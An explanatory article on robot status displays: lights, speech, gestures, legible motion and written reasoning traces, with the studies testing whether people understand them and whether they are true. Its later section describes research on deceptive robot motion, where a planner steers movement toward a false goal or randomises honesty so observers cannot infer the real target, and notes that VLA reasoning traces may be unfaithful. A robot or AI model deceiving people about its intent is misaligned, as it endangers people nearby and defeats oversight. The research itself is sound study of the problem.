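# Robot status displays: whether lights, expressions and stated plans show what a robot is really doing

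## What is a robot status display, and what has to go right for it to inform anyone?

A robot status display is any signal meant to inform people about a robot's state or next action. The most familiar form is a coloured lamp. Other forms include screens, warning tones, spoken phrases, gestures and animated faces, and some recent robots also display a written plan from their control software before they move. People need these signals because a robot's condition is hard to see from outside. A robot that has finished its task and one whose software has crashed both stand still. People who share a warehouse, a hospital or a pavement with robots have to decide whether to wait, walk past, help or keep away, and the display is often the best evidence they have.

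Suppose a delivery robot has stopped halfway along a hospital corridor, with a band of light glowing around its base, and a nurse comes up behind it pushing a trolley. MiR's *Light indicators and speaker*, a manual page for a similar transport robot, lists fourteen conditions for the light bands alone. The robot may be ready for a job, planning a path, charging, blocked, waiting for another robot to move, or being driven by hand. Another entry is "Relative move, ignoring obstacles". These conditions call for quite different responses from the nurse. MiR tells the sites that use its robots to train their staff in what the lights mean, but a visitor in the same corridor has had no training.

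### State, intent, signals and cues

The light can report part of the robot's internal state, meaning the variables inside the robot that affect what it does. These are its mode, goal, plan, confidence and faults, and who is controlling it. For example, the head of an Engineered Arts robot turns cyan when a remote human operator takes over, according to *Head LEDs*, a help page for owners of the firm's robots.

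*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) describes how to turn a robot's state into something lights can show. The robot, CoBot, carries objects and escorts visitors around a multi-floor building. Its software stores variables such as speed, battery level and a true-or-false value for whether something blocks the path. Logical expressions over these variables define "state features". For instance, "blocked by an obstacle" is true when the path-blocked variable is true and the current task is navigation. The robot's state at time t is the set of all features true then, S(t) = {s₁, s₂, …}.

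A robot may be escorting someone, about to turn and blocked all at once, but a strip of lights can show only one or a few of these states, so a designer has to choose. Baraka and Veloso put three causes into a single class, "interrupted": an obstacle, a user who pressed stop on the touch screen, and a faulty component. They reasoned that a light needs to convey the interruption more than the reason for it. That is probably right for most passers-by, but it is wrong for the nurse, whose trolley may be the obstacle.

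Some displays show the condition of the robot's instruments as well as their readings. *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a survey of graphics that people see through headsets and similar devices, distinguishes sensor readings, such as battery level or temperature, from the readiness of the sensors and motors themselves. A temperature reading can look normal but be unreliable because the thermometer has come loose.

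Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers on the subject and wrote that the term "intent" lacks a clear definition. They extracted 172 "intents" from those papers and sorted them into four types: coming motion, calls for attention, reports of state, and instructions to people. This classification is broad enough to count a report of a flat battery as an intent. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, borrow a narrower definition from the American Psychological Association, in which intent is a prior decision to perform a goal-directed action. Applied to a robot, this makes intent the part of its internal state that consists of the goal or plan its software has selected but the robot has not yet carried out. A claim about the robot's intent is then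 true or false depending on what the software has selected. For example, a robot that flashes its left indicator before its software has chosen any turn does not yet intend to turn left.

People also learn about robots from things that nobody designed to inform them. An explicit signal, such as a lamp, exists only to inform. An implicit cue informs as a by-product of acting, as when a robot slows down near a doorway. *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023) draws a similar line between adjusted motion and added visual, haptic or auditory signals, though a designer who shapes a motion so that people will read it has already blurred the line. Cues that nobody shaped are easy to misread. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, describe a Fetch robot, a wheeled research machine with one arm, that turned in a circle to recover its lost position.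 Onlookers took the turn for confusion or for extra care. (Holthaus and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" differently, for how much interpretation a signal needs. Their words for the distinction between lamp and by-product are "intentional" and "consequential".)

### From the world to the person's next step

For the light to help the nurse, the robot has to estimate the state of the world accurately, the light has to reflect that estimate, and the nurse has to read the light correctly and act on that reading. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

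Sensors cause the earliest failures. CoBot's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, returns errors in areas with a lot of sunlight. Estimates also go out of date. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a report on Google DeepMind's robot-control models, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) tested whether models could judge from camera images that a robot had completed a task. Many took so long that the scene had changed before they answered. Even with the better of two planning models, the robots ended a step too early or too late at a rate of 4%. A "task complete" lamp that followed those judgements would have repeated their errors.

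A robot's estimate of its own state is turned into a display by a rule that somebody wrote, and that rule can be wrong. In Baraka and Veloso's manuscript, a component's status is 1 when it is normal and 0 when it is faulty, but the printed definition of "Stopped because of faulty component" is true whenever any status is 1. A programmer who followed the definition exactly would light the fault signal on a healthy robot and switch it off only once every component had failed. This is surely a notation error, and nothing suggests that CoBot ran on it. But one inverted digit in a robot's code would be enough to make its display wrong, and nobody watching from the corridor could find the error.

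The person then has to interpret the signal, and manufacturers use different codes. According to SoftBank Robotics' *What do the LED lights mean*, steady blue on a cleaning robot means "paused" and slowly flashing blue means "cleaning". On a line-marking robot, according to TinyMobileRobots' *What Do the Different Status Colors Mean on the Robot*, blue means that the robot has received a command or has just finished a job. To signal a turn, MiR robots flash white, SoftBank robots flash orange, and OTTO Motors robots flash yellow. OTTO Motors' *AMR light strips meaning* says that codes may vary between manufacturers. Schreiter and colleagues used a yellow indicator like those on cars, and only 33% of answers interpreted it as a turn.

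A person who reads a display correctly may still be unable to act on it. MiR's robot turns on its signal lights two seconds before it moves off from a long standstill, and a nurse who understands them may not find anywhere to put a trolley in that time. More generally, Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people come to rely on machines, that operators may trust a system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

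The robot's internal state controls both its motors and its status lamp, usually by separate routes. An ordinary lamp doesn't affect the motors, so the robot moves the same way even if the lamp is wrong or missing, and driving well does not show that the lamp is accurate.

### Right about the estimate, wrong about the world

If glare from sunlight causes a false lidar reading in an empty corridor, the software can record an obstacle, which sets the path-blocked entry to true and turns on the "interrupted" light. The display code has then worked correctly and the light matches the robot's estimate, but that estimate is wrong.

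Holthaus and colleagues offer a rule for judging whether such a display is honest. Their typology, which draws on the study of animal communication, describes a robot's signal by five properties: its origin (biological, artificial or hybrid), its deliberateness, its reference (to the robot itself or to something outside it), its genuineness and its clarity. The corridor light is artificial, intentional, about the robot itself and, for an untrained visitor, far from clear. They judge genuineness, which can be "honest" or "deceptive", by comparing the signal with the information the robot has, whether or not that information is correct. Sensor failures and missing information can therefore make a signal false without making it deceptive. For example, a receptionist robot that points visitors to an office's old location is honest if nobody has updated its map.

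The rule is useful because it shows what needs repair. If a display is honest but false, the robot needs better sensing, whereas a display that misstates the robot's own information needs fixing itself. The rule doesn't help the nurse, who needs to know about the corridor. It also doesn't specify which parts of the robot count. Suppose a wheel sensor has logged a fault, but the program that controls the lamp never reads the log. A green lamp then matches the information in that program but conflicts with the log. The sensible standard is any internal state that affects what the robot does, wherever it is stored, because people assume that is what the lamp reports.

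### Tracking and trust

A display tracks a state if it changes when the state changes and otherwise stays the same. A lamp that is always green is correct while the robot is healthy, but it would also be green if the robot were broken. If a lamp turns red at random, it will coincide with some real faults but carry no information about any of them. An inspector can test for tracking by inducing a fault to see whether the lamp changes, then varying unrelated conditions to see whether it stays the same. Decoupling is the loss of tracking, when the display no longer depends on the state or action it is supposed to report.

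It always helps to ask which state a display tracks. The main colours on the TinyMobileRobots machine vary with the quality of its GPS signal, so they indicate how well the robot can determine its position. They don't show whether the painted line is straight, so the operator has to check that by looking at the ground.

Tracking is a property of the robot, while trust is an attitude held by the person. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. In their terms, trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, overtrust is trust that exceeds them, and distrust is trust that falls short. Experimenters can observe reliance but can only ask about attitudes, so behavioural definitions are easier to work with.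 Under these definitions, calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The hardest part of the definition to meet is "in the situation at hand." If a system works 99 days in 100, people are right to rely on it on those 99 days, but they can identify the other day only if something visible changes that day.

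### When the display is a sentence

CoBot's engineers named its variables, so they could connect a lamp to "path-blocked". Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. A VLA contains large arrays of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can simply connect a lamp to the one that means "about to drop the bottle". But some VLAs write a reasoning trace before the robot acts, describing the scene and the plan in text.

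The Gemini Robotics Team gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. One model plans the job and issues an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". A second, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, writes out steps that take a few seconds each, and may go down to single motions such as "move the gripper to the left". It adds this text to its input and then produces the movement. In one trial, a humanoid let a water bottle slip from its right hand, and the next line of the model's text was a plan to pick it up with the left.

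The developers used the text because it improved performance on tasks with many steps. They count its readability as a further benefit, since they could view the trace to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps. Google DeepMind (2025) advertised the model as one that "shows its process". In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* introduced a successor as the company's most capable VLA.

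Unlike a lamp, the trace does not exist only to inform. The robot computes it before the movement, so it can influence what the robot does. This is a reason to hope that the text matches the action, but it doesn't guarantee a match. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a trace faithful when it reflects the process that produces the action, and point out that a trace can improve performance without being faithful.

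### Understood, or true?

A robot status display informs people only if they understand its signal and the signal is true. Studies of robot displays often treat these two conditions as one, though they need different experiments. Schreiter and colleagues showed videos of a signalling robot to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 museum visitors. The museum trial was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. An experimenter with a handheld controller triggered the red pulse for "error" when the script called for it, although there was no error. Participants answered correctly if they chose the meaning that the researchers had assigned to the signal beforehand. This is a fair test of whether people understand the signals, but it doesn't test whether any robot would use them truthfully.

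A comprehension test can only measure distinctions that its answer options include. The same red pulse stood for both an internal error and a blocked path, and the options listed an error but no obstacle. Someone could therefore get full marks on both questions without being able to tell whether the robot needed a technician or needed a trolley moved out of its way.

A true signal is wasted if nobody understands it, but a false signal that people understand is often worse because they act on it, and making it clearer makes it more harmful. Comprehension is the obvious difficulty with lamps and tends to get the attention. It is rarely a problem with written plans, since anyone who reads the language can follow "pick up the water bottle with the left hand". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* infers better trust and safer operation directly from that readability. This inference holds only if the plan accurately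 describes the movement that follows, which people can't verify by reading the plan alone.

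## Do people understand a robot's lights?

People reliably understand a few robot lights, especially red for a fault. They misread many others, including some that engineers expected to be obvious. The lights on CoBot, Carnegie Mellon University's errand-running robot, are a well-documented attempt to make signals that need no explanation. CoBot has no arms, so it relies on passers-by to press lift buttons and load its basket. Its spoken requests last only a sentence and don't carry far, so Baraka and Veloso chose lights, which stay on and can be seen from a distance.

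### From variables to a strip of lights

CoBot's state features are based on variables that describe the job (the type of service, the current task and the planned route), its execution (such as the robot's location and how long something has blocked its path) or the robot itself. For example, the feature "asking for help at an elevator" is true when the robot's current task is "ask" and its location is an elevator.

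Baraka and Veloso then pair each feature s with the quantities v that could change how it looks, written ⟨s, v⟩. For example, they pair escorting with the percentage of the route covered, charging with the battery level, and being blocked with the time since the blockage began. They sort the pairs into three classes (progress towards a known goal, interruption, and waiting for a person) and give each class its own look.

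Mathematically, the light strip is a matrix. For n lamps, the animation A(t) has n rows and three columns, for red, green and blue, and each entry is an intensity between 0 and 100% that varies with time. Since an entry could be any function of time, the designers allow only a handful of shapes, such as a blink, a fade or a single change of colour. A repeating shape has a period T, which sets its speed, and a fraction D of that period during which the light is on or brightening. The feature selects the shape and its default settings, and the attached quantity can then adjust them. The body of the robot ended up with these lights:

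| State of the robot | Colour | Pattern | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escorting a visitor, or charging | Bright green on faint dark blue | A bar that fills from the bottom | Follows the distance covered or the battery level |
| Blocked | Red | Comes on quickly and fades slowly (D = 0.25) | One cycle every 1.5 seconds |
| Waiting for help | Soft blue | Brightens and dims like a siren (D = 0.5) | One cycle every 2 seconds |
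| Nothing to report | Soft blue | Steady | None |

Only the flashing separates a request for help from no message at all.

When several features are true at once, a preference function φ chooses which one the light strip shows. Being blocked outranks asking for help at a lift, which outranks escorting, because an escort can't continue until someone has cleared the way or pressed the button. Baraka, Paiva and Veloso (2015), in *Expressive Lights for Revealing Mobile Service Robot State*, print an earlier version of this ranking as a short loop. The program checks for an obstacle, checks for a lift only if there is no obstacle, and shows the progress bar only if neither applies. A visitor following CoBot therefore loses the progress bar whenever something blocks the way.

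Another strip, around the base, shows how the robot is moving. One side lights up before a turn, and the rest of the strip is green at low speed, orange at medium speed and red at high speed. On the body strip, however, red means that the robot can't move. Baraka and Veloso tested only the body strip on people, so their studies don't show whether anyone would confuse the two meanings of red.

The lights can also lag behind the robot's state. The controller plays one full cycle of a pattern before it checks for a new one, so a change may take up to two seconds to appear. This delay hardly matters when the robot is waiting at a lift, but it would matter if the lights were warning of sudden movement.

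### The CoBot studies

Baraka and Veloso based the colours and patterns on a vote among 38 people with a background in robotics, engineering or design. They told the voters what the robot was doing in each of three scenes, showed them three patterns at three speeds, and asked which fitted best. The voters chose colours separately, from still pictures. Red won clearly for "blocked", with 53% against 29% for orange, but soft blue won for "waiting" with only 39%. Chance could plausibly explain the vote on a pattern for "blocked" (p = 0.09), although Baraka and Veloso count it as a strong preference.

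The most popular design for the progress bar, with 27% of the vote, changed from red to green. Once the robot was at work, people found the red confusing because it already meant "blocked", so the designers replaced it with dark blue. The voters had judged each scene separately, although the signals in a light code have to work together.

*Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016) first reported an online test of the winning designs. Its 42 participants, few of whom had worked with robots, watched nine videos of CoBot and chose one of four explanations for what it did in each. The lights were on for half the participants and off for the rest. In one video, the robot steers around a person and then stops in front of a plant because its software counts a branch as an obstacle. In another, someone takes the coffee CoBot has delivered,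 but the robot stays where it is because nobody has confirmed that the task is over.

People chose the right explanation 75.7% of the time with the lights on and 56.1% with them off; guessing would have given 25%. The lights did not significantly affect people's confidence in their answers or their trust in CoBot, though people who saw the lights reported a larger gain in their trust in robots over the session. The videos left out the robot's speech and screen, so the study measured the benefit of lights when people have little else to go on. All three "blocked" videos involved obstacles. The designers meant the same red light to cover broken parts and a user's stop command, but they tested neither.

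A light can also change what people do. Baraka and Veloso parked CoBot by the lifts on three floors of a computer science building, with a request on its screen to press the lift button. Seven of 30 passers-by helped when its lights were off, compared with 17 of 30 when they showed the slow blue siren pattern. The effect varied a lot between floors. On one, the number of helpers rose from one to seven out of ten, and on another only from three to four.

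Baraka and Veloso attribute the effect to both the light's meaning and its ability to attract attention. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition in which the lights flashed without meaning anything. Attention probably explains much of the effect, since the written request was there in both conditions and a flashing light gives people a reason to look over and read it.

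### Which way is it going?

Direction seems easier to signal than "waiting". A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can set off sideways or backwards without turning first, so its body gives little hint of where it will go. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots* (2015), Szafir, Mutlu and Fong used an array of LEDs on the drone to show its direction of travel. Baraka and Veloso describe this as a low-level signal with little abstraction, since the light stands only for a direction.

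Lights that signal a robot's direction can be ambiguous. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (2018), Fernandez, John and colleagues fitted yellow lights to both sides of a wheeled robot and used them like a car's indicators. In a pilot study, 13 people met the robot in a corridor. Some took the blinking light to show where the robot would go, while others took it as an instruction to go that way themselves, which would put them in the robot's path.

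For the main experiment, the researchers built a corridor 17.5 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, and sent a person and the robot towards each other from opposite ends. The robot began to signal when the person was 7 metres away, changed lanes at 2.75 metres and stopped if the person came within 1 metre. At a normal walking pace, the person had about two seconds between the signal and the lane change. The robot always moved to its left because people in the pilot tended to choose that side, and the researchers wanted as many conflicts as possible so that any benefit from the lights would show.

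Some participants also saw a demonstration, though nobody drew their attention to it. The robot changed lanes once at the far end of the corridor, long before the two could get in each other's way. Of the 40 people in the analysis, ten saw each combination of lights and demonstration:

| What the person saw | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| No lights, no demonstration | 10 of 10 |
| Lights only | 9 of 10 |
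| Demonstration without lights | 7 of 10 |
| Demonstration with lights | 2 of 10 |

A conflict meant that the robot or the person had to stop, or that the person had to swerve at the last moment. The lights alone were almost useless, but they became very effective once the robot had shown people a single example of a blinking light followed by a lane change. The groups were small, and the robot took a curvier path when it gave a demonstration, which may itself have affected people's behaviour. Fernandez and colleagues also leave open whether one example could teach a signal that has no counterpart on the road. They planned for a working robot to perform a few lane changes in front of unfamiliar people, which seems practical in a university department but less so in a crowded station.

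Familiar signals have some appeal. *How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots* (Bacula, Mercer and colleagues, 2022) summarises work on factory robots in which driving signals suited the "turn" state because people knew them from the road. All of the new sets of lights outperformed the factory default. But people can like a signal because it is familiar and still misapply it. Some people who met the robot in the corridor read its light as an instruction to them, whereas drivers rarely have to ask whether another car's indicator is one.

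### Colours people share and colours they have to learn

Red and green have the most widely shared meanings. In *The Power of Color* (2018), Pörtner, Schröder and colleagues showed 56 Europeans videos of a mobile robot and asked them to choose suitable colours. More than 60% chose green for an active robot, and more than half chose red for an error.

People did not agree on which colour meant that a robot needed help, splitting between red, orange and yellow. People voting on CoBot's lights preferred soft blue for much the same message, and Schreiter and colleagues used flashing white, which only 39% of people recognised as a request for attention. Designers who want a light to mean "please help" will have to teach people what it means or add words.

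Even a red light can have several meanings. Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, screened 1,742 articles and kept ten studies of lights that convey a robot's operating state. Every study of a robot that was blocked, had an error or was not seeking interaction used red. A blocked robot may need someone to come over, while a robot that is not seeking interaction needs people to leave it alone. Someone who sees red can therefore tell that something is unusual without knowing whether to approach. Riener and colleagues found no study that had examined several of these overlapping states together.

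They also list green as the colour of robots seeking interaction in three of four studies. One of the three is CoBot's progress bar, which isn't a request to anybody (CoBot's request for help is blue), so the agreement on green as an invitation is weaker than their count suggests.

Flashing patterns don't fully make up for the shortage of distinct colours. Riener and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Cha and others in which red and orange conveyed an error better than blue or green, while neither the pattern nor its speed had a significant overall effect. Speed did affect how urgent a message seemed, but urgency doesn't tell a passer-by what the problem is.

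Colour codes also exclude some people. Red and green have the best-known meanings, but according to Riener and colleagues, roughly 8% of Caucasian men and possibly as many as 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men have trouble telling them apart. The CoBot video study had no colour-blind participants, so its results don't cover them. Colour associations also differ between cultures, and red can be more positive in China. Red is a good default signal for trouble on a robot in Europe, but it may not work everywhere.

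### Lights against words

A robot can use words instead of a code. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared text, speech, lights and body movement on one robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The team, based mainly at MIT, made 78 clips, each about ten seconds long, of the robot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. They recruited 210 people online and showed each person ten clips chosen at random. After each clip, people predicted the robot's next action from six options and rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence in the answer and their trust in the robot to move safely around people.

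The text and speech used the same short phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT". The lights showed a direction or indicated that the robot would give way. For body movement, Spot leaned or pointed its arm into a turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, and bowed, crouched or sat to give way. (This draws on research into legible motion, meaning motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal early.)

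People predicted the robot's next action correctly about 14% of the time with no signal, 44% with body movement, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding a matching signal to an explicit one did not improve accuracy, but people were most confident, at about 6.1 out of 7, when they saw two matching explicit signals.

Confidence was otherwise a poor guide to understanding. People who saw no signal did no better than chance, which is about 17% with six options, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence to about 4.2. People may not realise how little they know about a robot that gives no signal, and an ambiguous gesture can at least make them notice that there is something to work out.

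Some clips contained conflicting signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals matched, especially if body movement contradicted an explicit signal, but they were still at least as confident as when there was no signal. Trust fell only slightly, and none of the differences in trust between conditions was statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues had expected conflicting signals to have a larger negative effect.

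This is weak evidence that people would tolerate contradictory signals from a real robot. The participants risked nothing by guessing wrong and got no feedback on their predictions. They also saw only ten clips spread over nine types of signal, so they had little chance to notice that a particular signal was unreliable.

The video format probably inflated the results for words as well. The researchers enlarged the robot's display in every clip and showed participants a diagram of the signals beforehand. "TURNING LEFT" is also nearly identical to the answer option "Turn Left", so the 88% score for text largely measures whether participants could read. On a real pavement, people may see the robot from behind, speak another language or hear only traffic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online video may overestimate how well explicit signals work. They also note that they tested only one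 robot, did not optimise its movements and did not model cultural differences.

### From the screen to the room

In June 2026, Schreiter and colleagues published a direct comparison between video and a physical robot. Their robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights. For half of the signals, it also carried NAO, a small humanoid robot that could turn its head, gesture and speak. To announce a left turn, for example, NAO looked and pointed left and said "Turning left." The strip signalled the same turn with a sweep of yellow light.

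The share of answers that matched the intended meaning averaged 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. Scores fell more for the lights than for NAO's combined signals. Viewing conditions may explain some of this gap, since online participants could replay the videos while museum visitors watched the live robot in groups of 5 to 30. But the researchers had also screened off the museum area to reduce distractions, and a hospital corridor would have no such screening. Designers who rely on video scores should expect worse results where the robot is used.

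The combined signals beat the lights on all three messages for which the researchers had predicted an advantage:

| Message | Lights only | Gesture, gaze and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Turn | 33% | 77% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The red error light did far better than the others, as research on colour would suggest. Schreiter and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that simple lights are "equally effective" for errors, because the 14-point difference was significant in their own test. Still, they sensibly recommend lights for basic status and richer signals for what the robot is about to do.

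Speech seems to account for much of the advantage. When the robot met an obstacle, 54% of people chose "error" if NAO spoke and gestured, but only 28% did if it gestured silently. With a plain red light, 77% did. The 54% is harder to interpret because NAO said that the way was blocked and asked people to clear it. People had no "obstacle" option, so someone who understood every word could reasonably have answered that the robot was trying to get attention.

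### Displays that were correct by design

Like the museum trial, with its scripted messages, the other studies assume that the display is right and test whether people can read it. In the CoBot videos, the lights matched what the robot was doing, and the robot by the lifts did need someone to press the button. In the corridor, the robot always moved to the side it had signalled.

None of these robot studies tested a wrong signal shown on its own, though researchers have tested false signals on automated vehicles. The clips of Spot with conflicting signals come closest, since a robot can't turn left and right at once. But participants could see that those signals conflicted, whereas a single wrong light would give them no such warning.

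Suppose that the robot in the corridor experiment had demonstrated its indicator correctly at the far end and then, because of a wiring fault, blinked on the left while moving to the right. Most people who ignored the light or never learned its meaning tended towards the robot's left anyway, so many of them would have passed safely. Those who had learned the signal would have stepped to the robot's right, into its path.

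## How do movement, gaze and faces convey intent or emotion?

A robot that is going to pick up a cup has to move its hand to the cup at some point, so its movement is evidence of its goal even if no designer has added a signal. A status light, by contrast, can be wrong without changing what the robot does. Evidence from movement can come late or be hard to read, and viewers of the Spot clips predicted the robot's next action less accurately from its body than from lights or words. Roboticists have worked out the mathematics of shaping a movement so that it reveals the goal sooner, though the same mathematics can be used to make a movement misleading.

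### Predictable and legible paths

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can infer it from the movement early and with confidence.

Their model relies on an idea from psychology, that people expect others to act efficiently. It gives every path a cost, C, and assumes that an observer expects the robot to keep its costs low. Suppose the robot's hand started at S and has reached Q. The observer then judges each possible goal G by how costly it would be to reach G by way of the path so far, compared with the cheapest route from the start:

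P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here V(Q, G) is the minimum cost of a path from Q to G, P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable if the robot's path so far would be an inefficient way to reach it.

Imagine two cups on a table, 60 cm apart, with the robot's hand starting 50 cm from each. The robot wants the cup on the right, and an observer thinks at first that either cup is equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each 10 cm of movement cost 1. (Dragan and her co-authors usually add up squared velocity instead, which favours smooth paths.) The path so far costs the same whichever cup the robot wants, so that term cancels. The cups were also equally far away at the start, so the probability depends only on how much closer the hand now is to one cup than to the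 other:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(d_right − d_left))

The table compares four ways the hand can move for its first 10 cm before going straight to the right-hand cup. The distances d_right and d_left are in units of 10 cm.

| First 10 cm | Distance left to right cup | Distance to left cup | P(right) | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right cup | 40.0 cm | 48.2 cm | 69% | 50.0 cm |
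| Sideways to the right | 44.7 cm | 56.6 cm | 77% | 54.7 cm |
| Forwards, between the cups | 42.4 cm | 42.4 cm | 50% | 52.4 cm |
| Sideways to the left | 56.6 cm | 44.7 cm | 23% | 66.6 cm |

The straight path is predictable, but the path that first swings to the right is more legible. The swing makes the hand's path about 9% longer and would look odd to anyone who already knew the goal. The 2013 experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way.

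To plan a whole movement, the robot's software searches for the path with the highest legibility score. The score is the probability of the true goal averaged over the movement, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the time the movement takes. Without some limit, the search could produce wildly exaggerated paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, restricted it to paths that would not surprise an observer too much. People read the robot's goal better when the movement stayed within that limit, but movement beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was going to do.

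The formula also assumes an observer who can see exactly where every part of the robot is. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa replaced this observer with one who has a particular point of view. Someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table would see the sideways swing as a hand coming almost straight towards them, and might learn little from it about which cup the robot is reaching for. Legible motion still seems useful when the view is good. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, reports results suggesting that it makes physical work with a robot more fluent.

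In all these cases, the internal state is the goal the robot's planning software has selected. The planner computes the path from that goal, so a different goal produces a different path. Movement is therefore tied more closely to the internal state than a separately wired status light would be, but the planner can still use the goal to compute a misleading path.

### Raising the probability of the wrong cup

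To produce deceptive motion, the robot needs only a different target for its search. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, had the planner minimise the probability of the true goal along the path:

minimise ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) dt

With only two possible goals, this is the same as maximising the probability of the false one. In the bottom row of the table, the observer gives the right-hand cup only a 23% chance of being the goal, although the robot is heading for it.

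The researchers first asked six members of the public and a professional animator to design deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. In 67% of cases, the amateurs exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal before turning to the correct one. In 14% they switched between the goals, and in about 5% they kept to the middle for as long as possible. The formula can generate versions of all three strategies. For the middle path, the planner keeps the two probabilities as close together as it can.

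In a comparison of the three strategies with 313 online viewers, exaggeration towards the wrong goal deceived people most, followed by the middle path. Many viewers of the middle path were unsure, but a surprising number were very confident that the disc was heading for one goal or the other, even though its movement favoured neither.

A real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles also deceived online viewers about its target. When the arm finally swung towards the true target, some explained the change away, including one who thought it was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening".

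Twelve people then played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for before the robot could. The robot moved directly to its target in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought it had misled them on purpose. Two thought that a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought that the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. So people who see a misleading movement may not realise that the robot's planner chose it to mislead them, even in a game where they have a reason to suspect it. (Players' trust in the robot also fell, although it had broken no rule.)

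Exaggerating a robot's movement towards the wrong goal deceives people less when the robot does it repeatedly. In a study with 51 people and six rounds each, this deceived everyone in the first round, while the middle path deceived about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration had lost much of its effect. If a robot always heads for the wrong cup first, people can learn to expect the other cup.

Such a robot's movement still tracks its goal, since the path changes whenever the goal does. People have simply been reading the code backwards.

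A robot can make its movements uninformative by mixing truth and deception. The 2015 study modeled this as a game in which the person gains a point for inferring the robot's true goal and loses one for getting it wrong, while the robot's score is the reverse. The robot's best strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability, whether to convey the true goal or the false one. An observer then can't predict from its opening movement where it will finish, which is decoupling in the sense used here. In the experiment, the robot misled people in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and was honest in rounds 3 and 5. This deceived people more often overall than either exaggeration or the middle path alone. The honest rounds seem to have kept people believing the robot.

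Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception*, extended the idea of deceptive robot movement to 20 rounds, with 60 people and a simulated robot. Their program made the robot less likely to reuse a strategy, and it deceived people more effectively than choosing strategies at random. Sometimes the robot went straight to its true goal. Ayub and colleagues report that this could mislead people who had already seen the tricks, because a direct approach looks like the beginning of an exaggerated one. People who have learned to expect deception may therefore struggle to infer a robot's goal even when it moves straight towards it.

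Dragan and her colleagues point out that a robot can also use the inverse formula, which calculates how misleading a path would be, to check for accidental deception. Suppose an arm has to swing left around a jug to reach the cup on the right. The planner could estimate how many people would expect the arm to take the left-hand cup, then choose another route or add a spoken warning.

### Visible forethought and visible failure

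People also want to know whether a motionless robot is preparing to do something. Animators have long signaled that a character is about to act by having it look or lean first. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, applied this technique to PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The team, which included Dooley, a Pixar animator, made animated clips of the robot attempting everyday tasks such as opening a door. In some clips the robot showed forethought, for example by studying the door before reaching for the handle. In some it also reacted visibly to success or failure.

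In an online experiment, 273 people watched clips of a robot. When the robot showed forethought, people found it more appealing and were surer of what it was doing. It seemed smarter when it reacted to the outcome, even after a failure. But the robot had no planning software, so its show of forethought could not be true or false. The experiment shows that people respond to the appearance of deliberation, and they would presumably respond the same way to a real robot whose planner had crashed.

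A real robot may have to point its camera at the door handle before it can calculate a grip, in which case the look is an implicit cue that it is gathering information. But a designer could also add a pause that suggests thought to a robot that had finished planning in a fraction of a second. An observer could not distinguish this from a pause the robot needed for planning. An engineer could do so by making the planner take longer and checking whether the pause lengthens too.

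Makers of humanoid robots are still weighing conventional light and sound patterns against the anticipatory cues that animators use. An engineer in Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics* describes looking for a balance between the two on the company's Atlas robot.

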